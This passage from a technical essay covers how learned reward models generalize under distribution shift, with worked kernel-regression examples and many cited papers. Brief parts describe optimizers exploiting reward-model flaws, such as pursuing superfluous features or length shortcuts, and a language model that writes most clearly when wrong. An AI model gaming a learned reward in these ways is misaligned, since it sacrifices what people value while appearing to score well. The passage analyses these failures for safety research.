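If the correlation is 0.9 in training, the learned slope is 1.9 and the error is 0.19. The true reward has a variance of 3.8, so the model explains 95% of it. If the features are normally distributed, the model also ranks 93% of pairs correctly. A developer who tested the model on held-out answers from the same source would see no sign of a problem.

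Now suppose the new answers come from a language model that writes most clearly when it is wrong, so the correlation between clarity and accuracy becomes $-0.9$. With its slope of 1.9, the reward model now has an error of 3.43 and orders just 57% of pairs correctly. Clarity and accuracy mostly cancel out, so the variance of the true reward falls to only 0.2. Scoring every answer zero would therefore give an error of 0.2, about a seventeenth of the reward model's.

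More judgments of the original kind only narrow the model's uncertainty around a slope that is wrong for the new answers. With 100 noiseless judgments, the estimated slope typically lies within about 0.04 of 1.9, and with 10,000 it lies within about 0.004.

Selecting for high scores widens the gap between score and true reward. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 new answers, the model's score for it averages 4.8, while its true reward averages 0.25, which is only slightly better than picking at random. If people cared twice as much about accuracy, so that the true reward was $x_1+2x_2$, the learned slope would be 2.8 and the selected answer's true reward would average $-2.0$, compared with zero for a random answer.

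### Which approximation the learner converges to

Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, give the general theory for kernel ridge regression. Write $r$ for the true reward and $\mathcal H$ for the functions that the kernel can express. For any distribution $p$ of cases, there is a best approximation

$$f_p=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal H}\;E_{x\sim p}\big[(f(x)-r(x))^2\big],$$

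assuming that the minimum exists. As the number of judgments grows and the penalty $\lambda$ shrinks at a suitable rate, ordinary kernel ridge regression converges to $f_{\text{train}}$, the best approximation for the training distribution. Its squared error on new cases then splits in two, by Pythagoras' theorem:

$$E_{\text{new}}\big[(f_{\text{train}}-r)^2\big]=E_{\text{new}}\big[(f_{\text{new}}-r)^2\big]+E_{\text{new}}\big[(f_{\text{train}}-f_{\text{new}})^2\big].$$

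The first term on the right is the error that would remain even if the model had learned from the new distribution. The second is the error added by learning from the old one. In the clarity example, $f_{\text{new}}$ has a slope of 0.1, so the terms are 0.19 and $1.8^2=3.24$. In the candy example, they are 0.36 and 2.56. Most of the error in both examples comes from the change in distribution.

If the kernel can express the true reward, $f_{\text{train}}$ and $f_{\text{new}}$ both equal $r$, so both terms are zero. Unweighted training then converges to the right answer despite the shift, provided that the training cases cover the region where new cases fall. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (Della Vecchia, De Vito and colleagues, 2025) cites a stronger result by Ma and colleagues. When the kernel can express the true reward and the ratio of the new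 density to the training density is bounded, no method has a better worst-case rate than unweighted regression with a well-chosen penalty.

A richer kernel narrows the gap between $f_{\text{train}}$ and $f_{\text{new}}$ because it brings the best approximation closer to the true reward under every distribution. Kernels that can approximate any function of their inputs, such as the squared-exponential, close the gap completely. The gap can remain with linear and polynomial kernels, kernels built from a fixed number of random features, and additive kernels, which ignore interactions between features.

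However, a kernel that can learn any function of its inputs still can't learn the effect of an input it lacks. A squared-exponential kernel that uses only $x_1$ would learn the average reward at each level of clarity. In training that average is $1.9x_1$, the same function the linear kernel learned, so the error on the new answers is again 3.43. In terms of $x_1$ alone, the change isn't covariate shift, because the average reward at a given level of clarity has changed. Adding $x_2$ to the inputs would solve the problem, even with a linear kernel.

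### Reweighting the judgments

Importance weighting is the standard remedy when the model can't express the true reward. It multiplies the squared error on each judged case by

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)},$$

so that cases that are rare in training but common in the new situation count for more. In the formula for the posterior mean, this amounts to replacing the noise variance $s^2$ of each judged case with $s^2/w(x)$. The model treats judgments of relevant cases as more precise than the others. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the weights, the weighted learner converges to $f_{\text{new}}$.

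In small simulations, the training inputs were centred on 0 and the new inputs on 1.5, with some overlap, and the function to learn was $e^{-1/x^{2k}}$. At $k=1$ this function is smooth, and a squared-exponential kernel did slightly better without weighting. At $k=25$ it is almost a step function, which the kernel represents badly, and weighting helped. Weighting also clearly helped a linear model at $k=1$, because the unweighted line fitted the training data but not the new data.

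In these simulations the model had the right input and the wrong shape. Weighting is much less useful when a feature is missing. In the clarity example, $x_1$ has the same distribution before and after the shift, so weights computed from $x_1$ alone all equal 1 and change nothing. The correct weights also depend on accuracy:

$$w(x_1,x_2)=e^{-9.47\,x_1x_2}.$$

An answer one standard deviation above average in clarity and one below in accuracy gets a weight of about 13,000, while an answer one standard deviation above average in both gets less than 0.0001. A few answers would therefore determine the slope. The weights also have infinite variance, so the guarantee that Gogolashvili and colleagues prove doesn't cover this example. The variance is finite only if the new correlation is above 0.8, and for shifts that small, perfect weighting would lower the squared error by at most 0.01.

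Anyone who can measure accuracy well enough to compute the weights could also give that measurement to the reward model as an input. Even perfect weights would only lower the slope from 1.9 to 0.1, which changes the scores but not the ranking of answers, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring answer would still pick the same one.

Even where weighting addresses the problem, large weights can weaken the guarantees on how quickly error falls. Gogolashvili and colleagues give rates for a kernel with a fixed list of features, at the lowest smoothness their theorem covers. If the weights have an upper limit, the guaranteed error falls as $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of judgments. Without a limit, the rate can weaken to $n^{-1/4}$, so that halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as many judgments instead of four times as many. Capping the weights at a threshold that rises with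 $n$ recovers nearly all of the lost speed but introduces some bias.

*Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (Gogolashvili, 2022) gives a simpler result for a related problem, in which the frequency of each score changes but the cases that earn a given score stay the same. If the largest weight is $W$, then $n$ judgments have an effective sample size of about $n/W$, and no method can do better in general. In this problem, wrong weights cause an error that more data cannot remove.

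Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *High-Dimensional Kernel Methods under Covariate Shift* that weights have no effect on a model that fits every judgment exactly, because an error of zero stays zero whatever its weight. Large neural networks often come close to fitting this well. Gogolashvili and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which weighting affected a neural classifier early in training, but the effect faded as the network learned to separate its training examples. Weighting therefore does least for the models with the most capacity. This is fine if their capacity lets them express the true reward, but not if the input lacks a feature that the reward depends on.

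### False symmetries

A kernel can also merge cases because its designer assumed a symmetry that doesn't hold. Built-in symmetries are useful because a model that treats a photo and its mirror image as the same needs fewer examples. But a kernel that counts words and ignores their order treats "the robot warned the owner about the thief" and "the robot warned the thief about the owner" as the same.

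Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, calculate the minimum error that a false symmetry causes. They group cases into orbits, where an orbit contains all the cases that the symmetry turns into one another. The model can give each orbit only one score. The best choice is the average reward in the orbit, so the mean squared error is at least

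$$\sum_{\text{orbits}}P(\text{orbit})\times\text{variance of the reward within the orbit}.$$

If bought and stolen candy form one orbit, this gives the 0.36 from before. For classification, the minimum error is the share of cases whose label differs from the most common label in their orbit. Both bounds assume that the distribution of cases doesn't change. After a shift, the squared error also includes the squared difference between each orbit's old and new averages, which for the candy is the other 2.56.

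The bounds predict real errors fairly well. Wang and colleagues trained a network that treats an image of a digit as identical to its quarter-turn rotations and mirror images. A printed 6 turned upside down is a 9, so the theory predicts an accuracy of at most 90% on printed digits. The network reached 92.5%, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary one. It could beat the bound because in some fonts a rotated 9 isn't exactly a 6. Its accuracy was 63% on sixes and 76% on nines, while the ordinary network got at least 94% on both. A developer who checked only the overall accuracy would not see that the errors were concentrated in these two digits.

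An incorrect symmetry can help a reward model when there are few judgments to learn from. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), which introduced the distinction between correct and incorrect symmetries, calls an incorrect symmetry necessarily detrimental, which is right when data are plentiful. Suppose two actions have true rewards of $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, and each judgment has a noise variance of 1. With one judgment of each action, giving both actions the average of the two judgments produces a mean squared error of 0.51, while scoring them separately produces 1. Separate scores become better only after 50 judgments of each action. Ignoring a small difference can therefore sometimes make a reward model more accurate, but this advantage shrinks and eventually reverses as judgments accumulate.

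A symmetry can also link the judged cases to cases that never occur in the data. Wang and colleagues call such a symmetry extrinsic and show that it can do harm even without a shift, although the earlier paper suggested that it might help learning. They had a simulated robot push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. A network that treated mirror-image scenes as equivalent could tell left from right only by slight differences in the shade of the workspace, and it succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network.

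Extrinsic symmetries are a particular concern for a reward model because a distribution shift can make them incorrect. If raters only saw the robot warn its owner, ignoring word order causes no error in training, and tests on similar cases can't reveal a problem. The first time the robot considers warning the thief, the model gives that action the same score as warning the owner.

### Disagreement that a richer representation exposes

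Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that giving a reward model more distinctions can backfire when raters disagree with one another, although everything above seems to favour giving it as many as possible. The reward model they consider turns each response into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and then computes a score from that list. They measure excess loss, which is how much worse the model predicts raters' choices than someone who knew the exact share of raters preferring each response in every pair.

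They prove that excess loss is the sum of two parts:

- The embedding loss is the information lost because the embedding merges responses that raters distinguish.
- The agreement cost is what remains because no single score per response can reproduce the preferences, even as they appear after merging.

When raters' preferences run in a circle, no set of scores can agree with all of them. Suppose one rater ranks three responses $A,B,C$ from best to worst, another ranks them $B,C,A$, and a third ranks them $C,A,B$. Two thirds of the raters then prefer $A$ to $B$, two thirds prefer $B$ to $C$, and two thirds prefer $C$ to $A$. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a preference of two thirds requires a score gap of $\ln 2\approx0.69$. The three gaps ($A$ minus $B$, $B$ minus $C$, and $C$ minus $A$) would therefore have to add up to $3\ln 2$, but they add up to zero for any scores.

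Dong and colleagues give these responses two yes-or-no features: $(1,0)$ for $A$, $(0,1)$ for $B$ and $(1,1)$ for $C$. An embedding that keeps only the first feature merges $A$ and $C$, so the model must predict an even split between them. An embedding with both features separates all three responses, but the model then has to fit the whole circle, which it still can't do.

The example illustrates the two parts well, but the richer embedding does no harm in it. With both features, the best a model can do is give all three responses the same score, which has an excess loss of 0.057 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) per comparison of two different responses. With one feature, the best a model can do is also to score all three the same, so the excess loss is the same. All of this loss counts as embedding loss in one case and as agreement cost in the other.

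More generally, if the richer embedding keeps all the information in the poorer one, and training finds the best possible scores, the sum of the embedding loss and the agreement cost can't rise, because the model can still give the same scores it gave without the new distinctions. Dong and colleagues prove that a lower bound on the embedding loss falls as the embedding gets richer, while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. Those bounds don't establish that the sum rises, so the claim that richer representations can hurt depends on the experiments.

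Dong and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic preferences and three real datasets: Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human comparisons of chatbot responses). They embedded the items with pretrained sentence encoders and varied the number of dimensions. On all three real datasets, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as dimensions were added. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions on the synthetic data, Jester and Sushi. Dong and colleagues are more cautious about MT-Bench, saying only that the total may be lowest at an intermediate number.

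A fully fitted reward model should not get worse in this way when its embedding only gains information, so part of the rise may come from scores that gradient descent hadn't finished fitting. The team also tested direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. There they averaged the language model's implied rewards within each group of merged responses without refitting the model, so a finer grouping could raise the total. They didn't test either version on a new distribution of responses. The results are evidence that rater disagreement becomes more visible with a richer embedding, but not that merging cases helps in new situations.

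Another of their results concerns optimization. Suppose training shifts a language model towards responses with high scores, while the embedding stays the same. The squared information loss then changes by exactly the covariance between that loss and the extra probability the shift gives to each pair of responses. The loss grows if the high-scoring responses are also the ones whose differences the embedding hides. The training doesn't prevent this, because the reward model can't represent those differences. In a synthetic test that alternated between fitting the reward and shifting the responses, total excess loss increased over ten rounds.

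### Missing features and superfluous ones

A developer who is unsure whether a feature matters can leave it out and risk a missing feature, or include it and risk a superfluous one. More data reduces the error from a superfluous feature but not the error from a missing one. Suppose the true reward is $x_1$ alone, and the model also has an irrelevant feature, $x_3$, whose correlation with $x_1$ is 0.9 in training. The prior gives each feature's weight a variance of 1, and the judgments have a noise variance of 1. If the sample has the same correlation, the model's average weight on $x_3$ is 0.23 after ten judgments, 0.04 after 100 and 0.005 after 1,000.

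If the two features are perfectly correlated in training, the model gives each a weight of 0.5 however much data the developer adds. The developer can fix this by collecting a few cases where one feature changes without the other. But no choice of cases fixes a missing feature, because the model has no way to represent the information.

Superfluous features do cause trouble in practice, where data are limited and features are many. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) explains that well-chosen features let a robot learn from little human input, but even experts find them hard to choose. A flexible network that works from raw inputs avoids the choice, but many reward functions then fit the same human input. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) tested reward models with distractor features, which correlate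 with the reward without causing it. Optimizing the learned reward moved the agent's behaviour much further from the behaviour in the training data than it did without distractors. An optimizer can pursue a superfluous feature for its own sake, much as it can exploit a shortcut such as length. When a feature is missing, the optimizer can give up something people value without lowering its score.

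Some irrelevant features are harmless. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) presents ALGAE, which uses a language model to find features missing from a robot's reward. Simply prompting a language model for features or rewards tended to produce many irrelevant features. ALGAE did better overall, but the simpler approaches came close on a task where a robot arm had to keep a cup upright, because the robot could do this while also pursuing the irrelevant features.

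Adding a feature whenever the robot makes a mistake isn't safe either. In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues note that a robot may already have the right feature but have learned it in a way that fails in new surroundings. If it learns another feature each time, its list of features grows without limit and it starts to pick up spurious correlations. They propose checking whether the feature is absent or badly learned before adding anything.

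People can also fail to teach a robot about a feature it already has. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot has a list of candidate features, but its human teacher attends so little to some of them that the demonstrations carry almost no information about their weights. The robot detects these features and asks for explanations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to choose which comparisons to show people. This kind of error is correctable because the prior gives the feature some weight and a well-chosen question supplies the missing data. Both methods assume that the feature is on the list, so neither would discover that the candy robot needs a feature for whether it paid.

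## How strongly the prior favours each pattern

A reward model can have the right feature but hardly use it because its prior gives that feature very little weight. More judgments correct this error, but the number required depends on the weights of all the other patterns as well. Kernel regression theory predicts that number and how much a wrong weight will matter when the cases change.

### The share of each pattern that a learner recovers

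Any reward that the kernel can express is a sum of the kernel's eigenfunctions $\phi_i$, each multiplied by a coefficient $a_i$:

$$r(x)=\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x).$$

By convention, the square of each eigenfunction averages 1 over the training cases, and the product of any two different eigenfunctions averages 0. Pattern $i$ therefore contributes $a_i^2$ to the average square of the reward.

What a learner recovers of each pattern varies with the cases in its sample. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, calculated the average over all samples of $n$ judged cases. The average prediction is

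$$\sum_i L_i\,a_i\,\phi_i(x),\qquad L_i=\frac{n\eta_i}{n\eta_i+\kappa}.$$

- $\eta_i$ is the eigenvalue, the weight that the prior gives pattern $i$.
- $L_i$ is the learnability of pattern $i$, the share of it that the learner recovers. It lies between 0 and 1.
- $\kappa$ (kappa) is a positive number that is the same for every pattern.

The learner recovers half of a pattern whose weight is $\kappa/n$. It recovers 91% of a pattern with ten times that weight, and 9% of one with a tenth of it. The value of $\kappa$ comes from the equation

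$$\kappa=s^2+\sum_i\eta_i(1-L_i),$$

where $s^2$ is again the assumed noise variance. The sum is the prior weight on everything the learner hasn't recovered yet, so the unlearned patterns act as extra noise while it learns the others.

Since each $L_i$ depends on $\kappa$, the unknown is on both sides. Multiplying the equation by $n/\kappa$ and rearranging gives

$$\sum_i L_i+\frac{n s^2}{\kappa}=n.$$

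The left side falls steadily as $\kappa$ rises, so only one value solves the equation. A computer can find it by adjusting a guess, raising it if the left side is too large and lowering it if the left side is too small.

This formula explains why the earlier pair of actions with similarity 0.99 needed 20 judgments each before the model recovered half of the difference between their scores. The pattern of opposite scores had a weight $\eta_i$ of 0.005, and $\kappa$ was the noise variance, 0.2, because both actions received the same number of judgments. So $n\eta_i$ equals $\kappa$ at $n=40$, which is 20 judgments per action.

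### A fixed budget

If the learner assumes no noise, the last equation reduces to $\sum_i L_i=n$, so the learnabilities add up to the number of judged cases. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Eigenlearning Framework* that this holds exactly for every kernel and every individual sample, as long as the matrix of training similarities has an inverse. If the learner assumes noise, the total is less than $n$.

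Simon and colleagues measure the learnability of a pattern by treating it as the true reward, training on it, and averaging the product of the pattern and the resulting prediction. A learner that fits $n$ judgments exactly projects the reward onto a space with $n$ dimensions, so the learnabilities of any complete set of patterns add up to $n$. Changing the kernel changes which patterns the learner recovers, but not this total. Simon and colleagues call this a conservation law, and their proof doesn't need $\kappa$. They also prove that raising one pattern's weight never lowers its own learnability and never raises that of any other pattern.

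No prior can therefore be good for every reward, and putting weight on irrelevant patterns leaves less for relevant ones. Suppose there are 100 patterns, the true reward uses only 10 of them, and the learner has 20 noiseless judgments.

| Prior | Learnability of relevant patterns | Learnability of irrelevant patterns | Judgments needed to recover half of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50 |
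| Relevant patterns 100 times heavier | 0.93 | 0.12 | 6 |
| Irrelevant patterns 100 times heavier | 0.003 | 0.22 | 94 |

With equal weights, each pattern gets a hundredth of the 20 units. If the relevant patterns have weight 100 and the others weight 1, $\kappa/n$ must be 7.4 for the total to be 20. Each relevant pattern then has learnability $100/107.4$, and each irrelevant one $1/8.4$. Swapping the weights raises $\kappa/n$ to 351 and gives each relevant pattern learnability $1/352$.

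Even under the favourable prior, more than half of the budget goes to irrelevant patterns, because there are so many of them. Simon and colleagues show that each new judgment adds to the learnability of a pattern in proportion to $L_i(1-L_i)$, so half-recovered patterns gain the most. Under the unfavourable prior, the twenty-first judgment would hardly help, because the 10 relevant patterns together would get about 0.2% of it.

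Extra judgments can also fail to help because training stops too soon. Stopping early has much the same effect as assuming more noise. Simon and colleagues use this to explain the "deep bootstrap", the earlier finding that a neural network's test error after a given number of training steps hardly depends on the size of its training set, unless the set is so small that the network has already fitted it exactly. In the kernel version, $\kappa/n$ is roughly the inverse of the training time early in training. Patterns with weights much smaller than $\kappa/n$ remain mostly unlearned however many judgments the developer adds, and only longer training helps.

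Some rewards have nearly all their variance in patterns that are light for a whole class of kernels. Suppose an answer has 21 places where a negation could appear, each negation reverses the answer's meaning, and the reward is $+1$ for an even number of negations and $-1$ for an odd number. This is a parity problem, which Simon and colleagues study for rotation-invariant kernels, including the squared-exponential kernel and the kernels of very wide, fully connected networks. With an odd number $d$ of yes-or-no features, the parity pattern is the least learnable of $2^{d-1}$ patterns, so by the conservation law its learnability from $n$ judgments is at most $n/2^{d-1}$. Although a person could state the rule in one sentence, getting the mean squared error down to one half with 21 features takes at least 307,000 judgments.

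### Whether the reward lies in the favoured patterns

Learnability also determines the error on new cases of the same kind as the training cases. For noiseless judgments, the mean squared error is

$$E_{\text{train}}=\frac{n}{n-\sum_i L_i^2}\sum_i(1-L_i)^2a_i^2.$$

The sum is the part of the reward that the average learner misses. The factor in front is larger than 1 because each learner has a different sample of cases and so differs from the average.

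If the reward in the 100-pattern example has a variance of 1, its error after 20 judgments is 0.80 with equal weights and 0.01 with the favourable prior. With the unfavourable prior the error is 1.28, which is worse than the error of 1 from scoring every case zero. The judgments make the model worse because it attributes the differences between the judged cases to the irrelevant patterns. Simon and colleagues find that, if the learner assumes no noise, the first judgment increases a pattern's error when the pattern's weight is below $\sum_j\eta_j^2/(2\sum_j\eta_j)$. That threshold is 50 in the example, and the relevant patterns have a weight of 1.

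Canatar and colleagues use the term task-model alignment for how much of a reward lies in the patterns that a kernel favours. They measure it by the share of the reward's average square that lies in the heaviest pattern, in the two heaviest, and so on. If this cumulative share is higher for one reward than for another at every number of patterns, the kernel learns the first reward with a smaller relative error at every sample size. This comparison assumes the same kernel, the same distribution of cases and no noise.

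A neural tangent kernel describes how an extremely wide neural network learns. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, one such kernel needed fewer examples to tell 0s from 1s than to tell 8s from 9s. Its eigenvalues, the weights it gives to different patterns, were very similar on the two tasks, so they couldn't explain the difference. However, the cumulative share of the task captured by the most heavily weighted patterns rose faster for 0s and 1s. A developer therefore can't judge a prior by its weights without knowing which patterns the reward uses.

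Perfect representational alignment doesn't guarantee high task-model alignment for every human value. This may be why Wynn and colleagues' agent did much worse on compassion than on morality when it used the human kernel.

### Which patterns matter in new situations

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, extended the error formula to covariate shift. Write $u_i=(1-L_i)a_i$ for the part of pattern $i$ that the average learner misses, and $\sigma^2$ for the actual noise variance of the judgments. The mean squared error in new situations is then

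$$E_{\text{new}}=\sum_{i,j}O_{ij}\,u_iu_j+\frac{\sum_i O_{ii}L_i^2}{n-\sum_i L_i^2}\Big(\sigma^2+\sum_i u_i^2\Big),\qquad O_{ij}=E_{\text{new}}\big[\phi_i(x)\phi_j(x)\big].$$

The numbers $O_{ij}$ form the overlap matrix. A diagonal entry, $O_{ii}$, is the average square of pattern $i$ in the new situations, which measures how prominent the pattern is there. An off-diagonal entry measures how much two patterns rise and fall together. In the training distribution, every diagonal entry is 1 and every other entry is 0, so the formula reduces to the earlier one.

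Suppose 2% of a household robot's judged cases involve a guest's belongings, and the reward model scores those cases too high by 1 but gets all the others right. On held-out cases from the same distribution, its mean squared error is 0.02. Then guests come to stay, and half of the robot's decisions involve their belongings. The missed pattern, scaled so that its average square is 1 in training, is zero for the family's things and about 7.1 for a guest's. In the new situations its average square is 25, so the error rises to $25\times0.02=0.5$.

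The held-out test weighted the missed pattern by its prominence in training, so it correctly measured error on the training distribution but not in new situations. A larger test of the same kind would only measure the 0.02 more precisely. Della Vecchia and colleagues point out more generally that errors measured on samples from the training distribution are a biased estimate of error on a new distribution.

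Testing each pattern separately isn't enough either. Suppose the learner misses two patterns, each of which adds 0.1 to the error in training, and both are as prominent in the new situations as in training. The combined error rises from 0.2 to 0.4 if the two patterns now always take the same value, and falls to zero if they always take opposite values, because the errors cancel. Only the off-diagonal entries differ between these cases.

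The second half of the formula concerns patterns that the learner has picked up, including ones unrelated to the reward. Under the unfavourable prior in the 100-pattern example, a learner with 20 judgments accidentally puts some score on irrelevant patterns. If new situations make the average squares of the 90 irrelevant patterns ten times as large, the error rises from 1.28 to 3.8, even though the relevant patterns are as prominent as before. A heavy weight on irrelevant patterns therefore uses up the learnability budget and does further harm if new situations make those patterns more prominent.

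### Shifts that help and shifts that harm

Changing the distribution of cases can also lower the error, because the new cases may fall where the model is accurate. The error is lowest when the test distribution contains only the case on which the model has the smallest error. With a linear kernel and a linear reward, halving the variance of the new cases in every direction halves the error.

Canatar and colleagues searched for helpful and harmful test distributions using 1,000 MNIST images of 8s and 9s. The training distribution was uniform over these images, and the target was $-1$ for one digit and $+1$ for the other. They adjusted each image's probability in the test distribution step by step, once to lower the predicted error and once to raise it. Images with high probability in the helpful distribution had low probability in the harmful one. The errors of kernel regression and of trained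 networks with 2,000 units per hidden layer closely followed the predictions. Compared with testing on the training distribution, error was lower on the helpful distribution and higher on the harmful one.

A related test used images that the model misclassified after noise was added. The search for a harmful distribution gave these images much more probability than the search for a helpful one did. Both searches required the correct labels, which a developer doesn't have for cases that nobody has judged.

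Whether a shift helps can depend on how many light patterns the kernel has. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) divides shifts into beneficial and malignant ones, and finds that a shift can change from one kind to the other as the number of parameters grows. Suppose a learner with 100 judgments fully recovers 10 heavy patterns and spreads its remaining 90 units of learnability evenly over the light ones. The new situations double the average square of the heavy patterns and halve that of the light ones. By the formula above, the error due to noisy judgments falls by a fifth if there are 200 light patterns. If there are 10,000, it nearly doubles, because the learner recovers so little of each light pattern that the heavy ones account for most of this error.

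A developer who knows what the new situations will be can also choose training cases to suit them. In one of Canatar and colleagues' linear examples, the reward depends on 60 directions, but 40 of them account for about 99.5% of it. With 40 noiseless judgments and no penalty, training cases that vary only in those 40 directions leave an error of about 0.5% of the reward's variance. Cases that vary in all 60 leave about a third, because 40 units of learnability are then spread across 60 patterns. With 60 judgments, the broader training set removes the error, while the narrower one never gets below 0.5%. If the new situations vary mostly in the other 20 directions, that small remainder becomes most of the error.

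A search for the best training distribution for 30 MNIST images showed a similar trade-off. The resulting distribution gave more weight to images near the centre of their class. It worked better than uniform sampling with 30 examples, but could work worse with more. For reward models, this suggests that a small set of typical cases is useful at first but not enough on its own.

New situations outside the range of the training cases took many more judgments to learn. Canatar and colleagues used a kernel made of a fixed number of waves, and a reward that repeats at regular intervals. When the training cases were spread uniformly over the range of interest, one judgment per wave was enough. When they covered only part of that range, learning the rest took roughly 100 to 250 judgments per wave. Over a short part of the range, some combinations of the waves are almost flat, so their weights under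 the training distribution are close to zero. More judgments from the same part can still correct the resulting error in principle, but a developer would probably do better to collect some cases from the missing range.

### Learning curves when the weights are wrong

Sollich's *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models* studies learners that have the right patterns but give them the wrong weights. As in Wynn and colleagues' derivation, the student's kernel differs from the teacher's. Here the true reward is a random draw from the teacher's Gaussian process. The two kernels have the same eigenfunctions (the patterns), but their eigenvalues (the weights) and the assumed noise can differ. Sollich calculated the learning curve, the average error as a function of the number of judgments.

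In one setting, each case is a list of yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally common, and both kernels depend only on how many features two cases share. The patterns are single features and products of two, three or more features. For example, a two-feature pattern might make an answer good if it is blunt or about a bereavement, but bad if it is both. A list of 100 features gives 100 single-feature patterns, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and all patterns with the same number of features have the same weight.

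When there are many features, the student learns in stages. It learns the single features from several hundred judgments but needs thousands to start learning the pairs. In between, its test error plateaus at a level equal to the part of the true reward that lies in pairs and larger combinations. This level is the same for every student of this kind, whatever its weights. A developer whose test error stopped improving at 500 judgments might blame disagreement among the raters, when the model needed more judgments to learn how features interact.

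The error can rise between plateaus if the student assumes too little noise, because it then fits the effects of larger combinations with the patterns it is currently learning. This overfitting is worst when the number of judgments is close to the number of patterns in the current stage. Each stage can produce a peak, so a curve can have arbitrarily many. Sollich simulated students with only ten features and found up to three peaks.

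Such a peak can be large. In the 100-pattern example, under the unfavourable prior, the formula gives an error of 1.28 after 20 noiseless judgments, 11.6 after 89, and zero after 100. At 89 judgments, the model is fitting almost the whole reward with 90 patterns unrelated to it. A developer who compared the results at 20 and 89 judgments would conclude that more data makes the model worse, even though 11 more judgments would eliminate the error.

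Using the data to adjust the prior can prevent these peaks. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) describes a follow-up in which Sollich set the student's length scale and noise level to the values that made the observed judgments most probable. With yes-or-no features, the peaks disappeared and the error fell steadily.

Wrong weights can also slow learning permanently. For cases spread evenly along a line, the patterns are waves, as they were for cases on a loop. Suppose the teacher's weights fall as $q^{-4}$, where $q$ is the number of cycles in a wave. Once noise dominates, a student with the same weights needs 2.5 times as many judgments to halve its error. A student whose weights fall as $q^{-2}$ needs 4 times as many, and one whose weights fall as $q^{-20}$ needs about 100 times as many. If the student uses a squared-exponential kernel, its weights fall faster than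 any power of $q$, and its error shrinks only logarithmically. Giving fine patterns too little weight slows learning much more here than giving them too much.

### How far the formulas hold

The conservation law is a theorem, but Canatar and colleagues derived their error formulas with the replica method from statistical physics, which isn't fully rigorous. The derivation needs the average of $\log Z$ over all possible training sets, where $Z$ is a sum over all the functions that the learner might choose. That average is too hard to calculate directly. The method instead averages $Z^m$, which describes $m$ copies, or replicas, of the learner with the same training set. It then uses the identity

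$$E[\log Z]=\lim_{m\to0}\frac{E[Z^m]-1}{m}.$$

The calculation works for whole numbers of copies, and the physicist assumes that the result still holds as $m$ shrinks to zero. Canatar and colleagues also assume that the copies are interchangeable, that the number of judged cases is very large, and that the learner's errors on the training cases follow a normal distribution.

The formulas work well in practice even when some of these assumptions fail. Canatar and colleagues found that the formulas accurately predicted average learning curves with only a few examples, though results varied considerably between individual training sets of that size. Simon and colleagues derived the same in-distribution formula without the replica method, by combining the conservation law with a similar normality assumption. Their predictions matched kernel regression and neural networks on artificial data and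 two image datasets. In one of these experiments, the predictions remained accurate for networks as narrow as 20 units per layer.

Later work has made parts of the theory more rigorous. In *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024) prove the in-distribution formula with explicit bounds on its error, under conditions on the kernel's eigenfunctions. The formula's predictions also closely matched experiments on MNIST with up to 20,000 images. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) derives an exact large-sample formula for random-feature models on new distributions, using random matrix theory instead of the replica method.

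The assumption of normality is most doubtful for rare situations, which are often the ones that matter for safety. The pattern for the guest's belongings is zero in 98% of cases and large in the rest, so its distribution is far from normal. A set of twenty judged cases includes no guest about two thirds of the time. A formula for the average learner averages over learners that saw a guest and learners that didn't, but a developer has only one learner.

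The formulas also can't be right for every kernel, because they use only the weights and the reward's coefficients. Viering and Loog cite work by Sollich and Halees, who constructed learning problems with identical eigenvalues but different learning curves. The theory also assumes a fixed kernel, whereas training a neural reward model usually changes its features.

In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that the order of learning stays the same after this change. For rotation-invariant kernels, they estimate each pattern's weight from the spread of the data. The patterns are approximately polynomials, and each one's weight is the product of the variances of the directions it uses, times a factor that depends on the polynomial's degree. These estimates were accurate enough to predict learning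 curves on several image datasets. On one of these datasets, CIFAR-5m, networks that were free to change their features also learned the polynomials in the predicted order.

If the same rule held for reward models, a feature's weight would depend on how much it varies in the model's inputs, regardless of how much people care about it. If accuracy had a hundredth of the variance of length, the prior would give it a hundredth of the weight, and would give the square of accuracy a ten-thousandth of the weight of the square of length. A developer could raise the weight of accuracy without changing the kernel by collecting answers that differ more in accuracy.

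## Smoothness, length scale and default value

A reward model with the right features, weighted in the right order, can still generalize a judgment too far or not far enough. The length scale sets how far a judgment about one case affects the predicted reward for others, the smoothness sets how abruptly the reward can change between cases, and the default value is the reward predicted for cases too far from any judged one. An error in any of these can do serious harm beyond the judged cases even if it does almost no harm among them.

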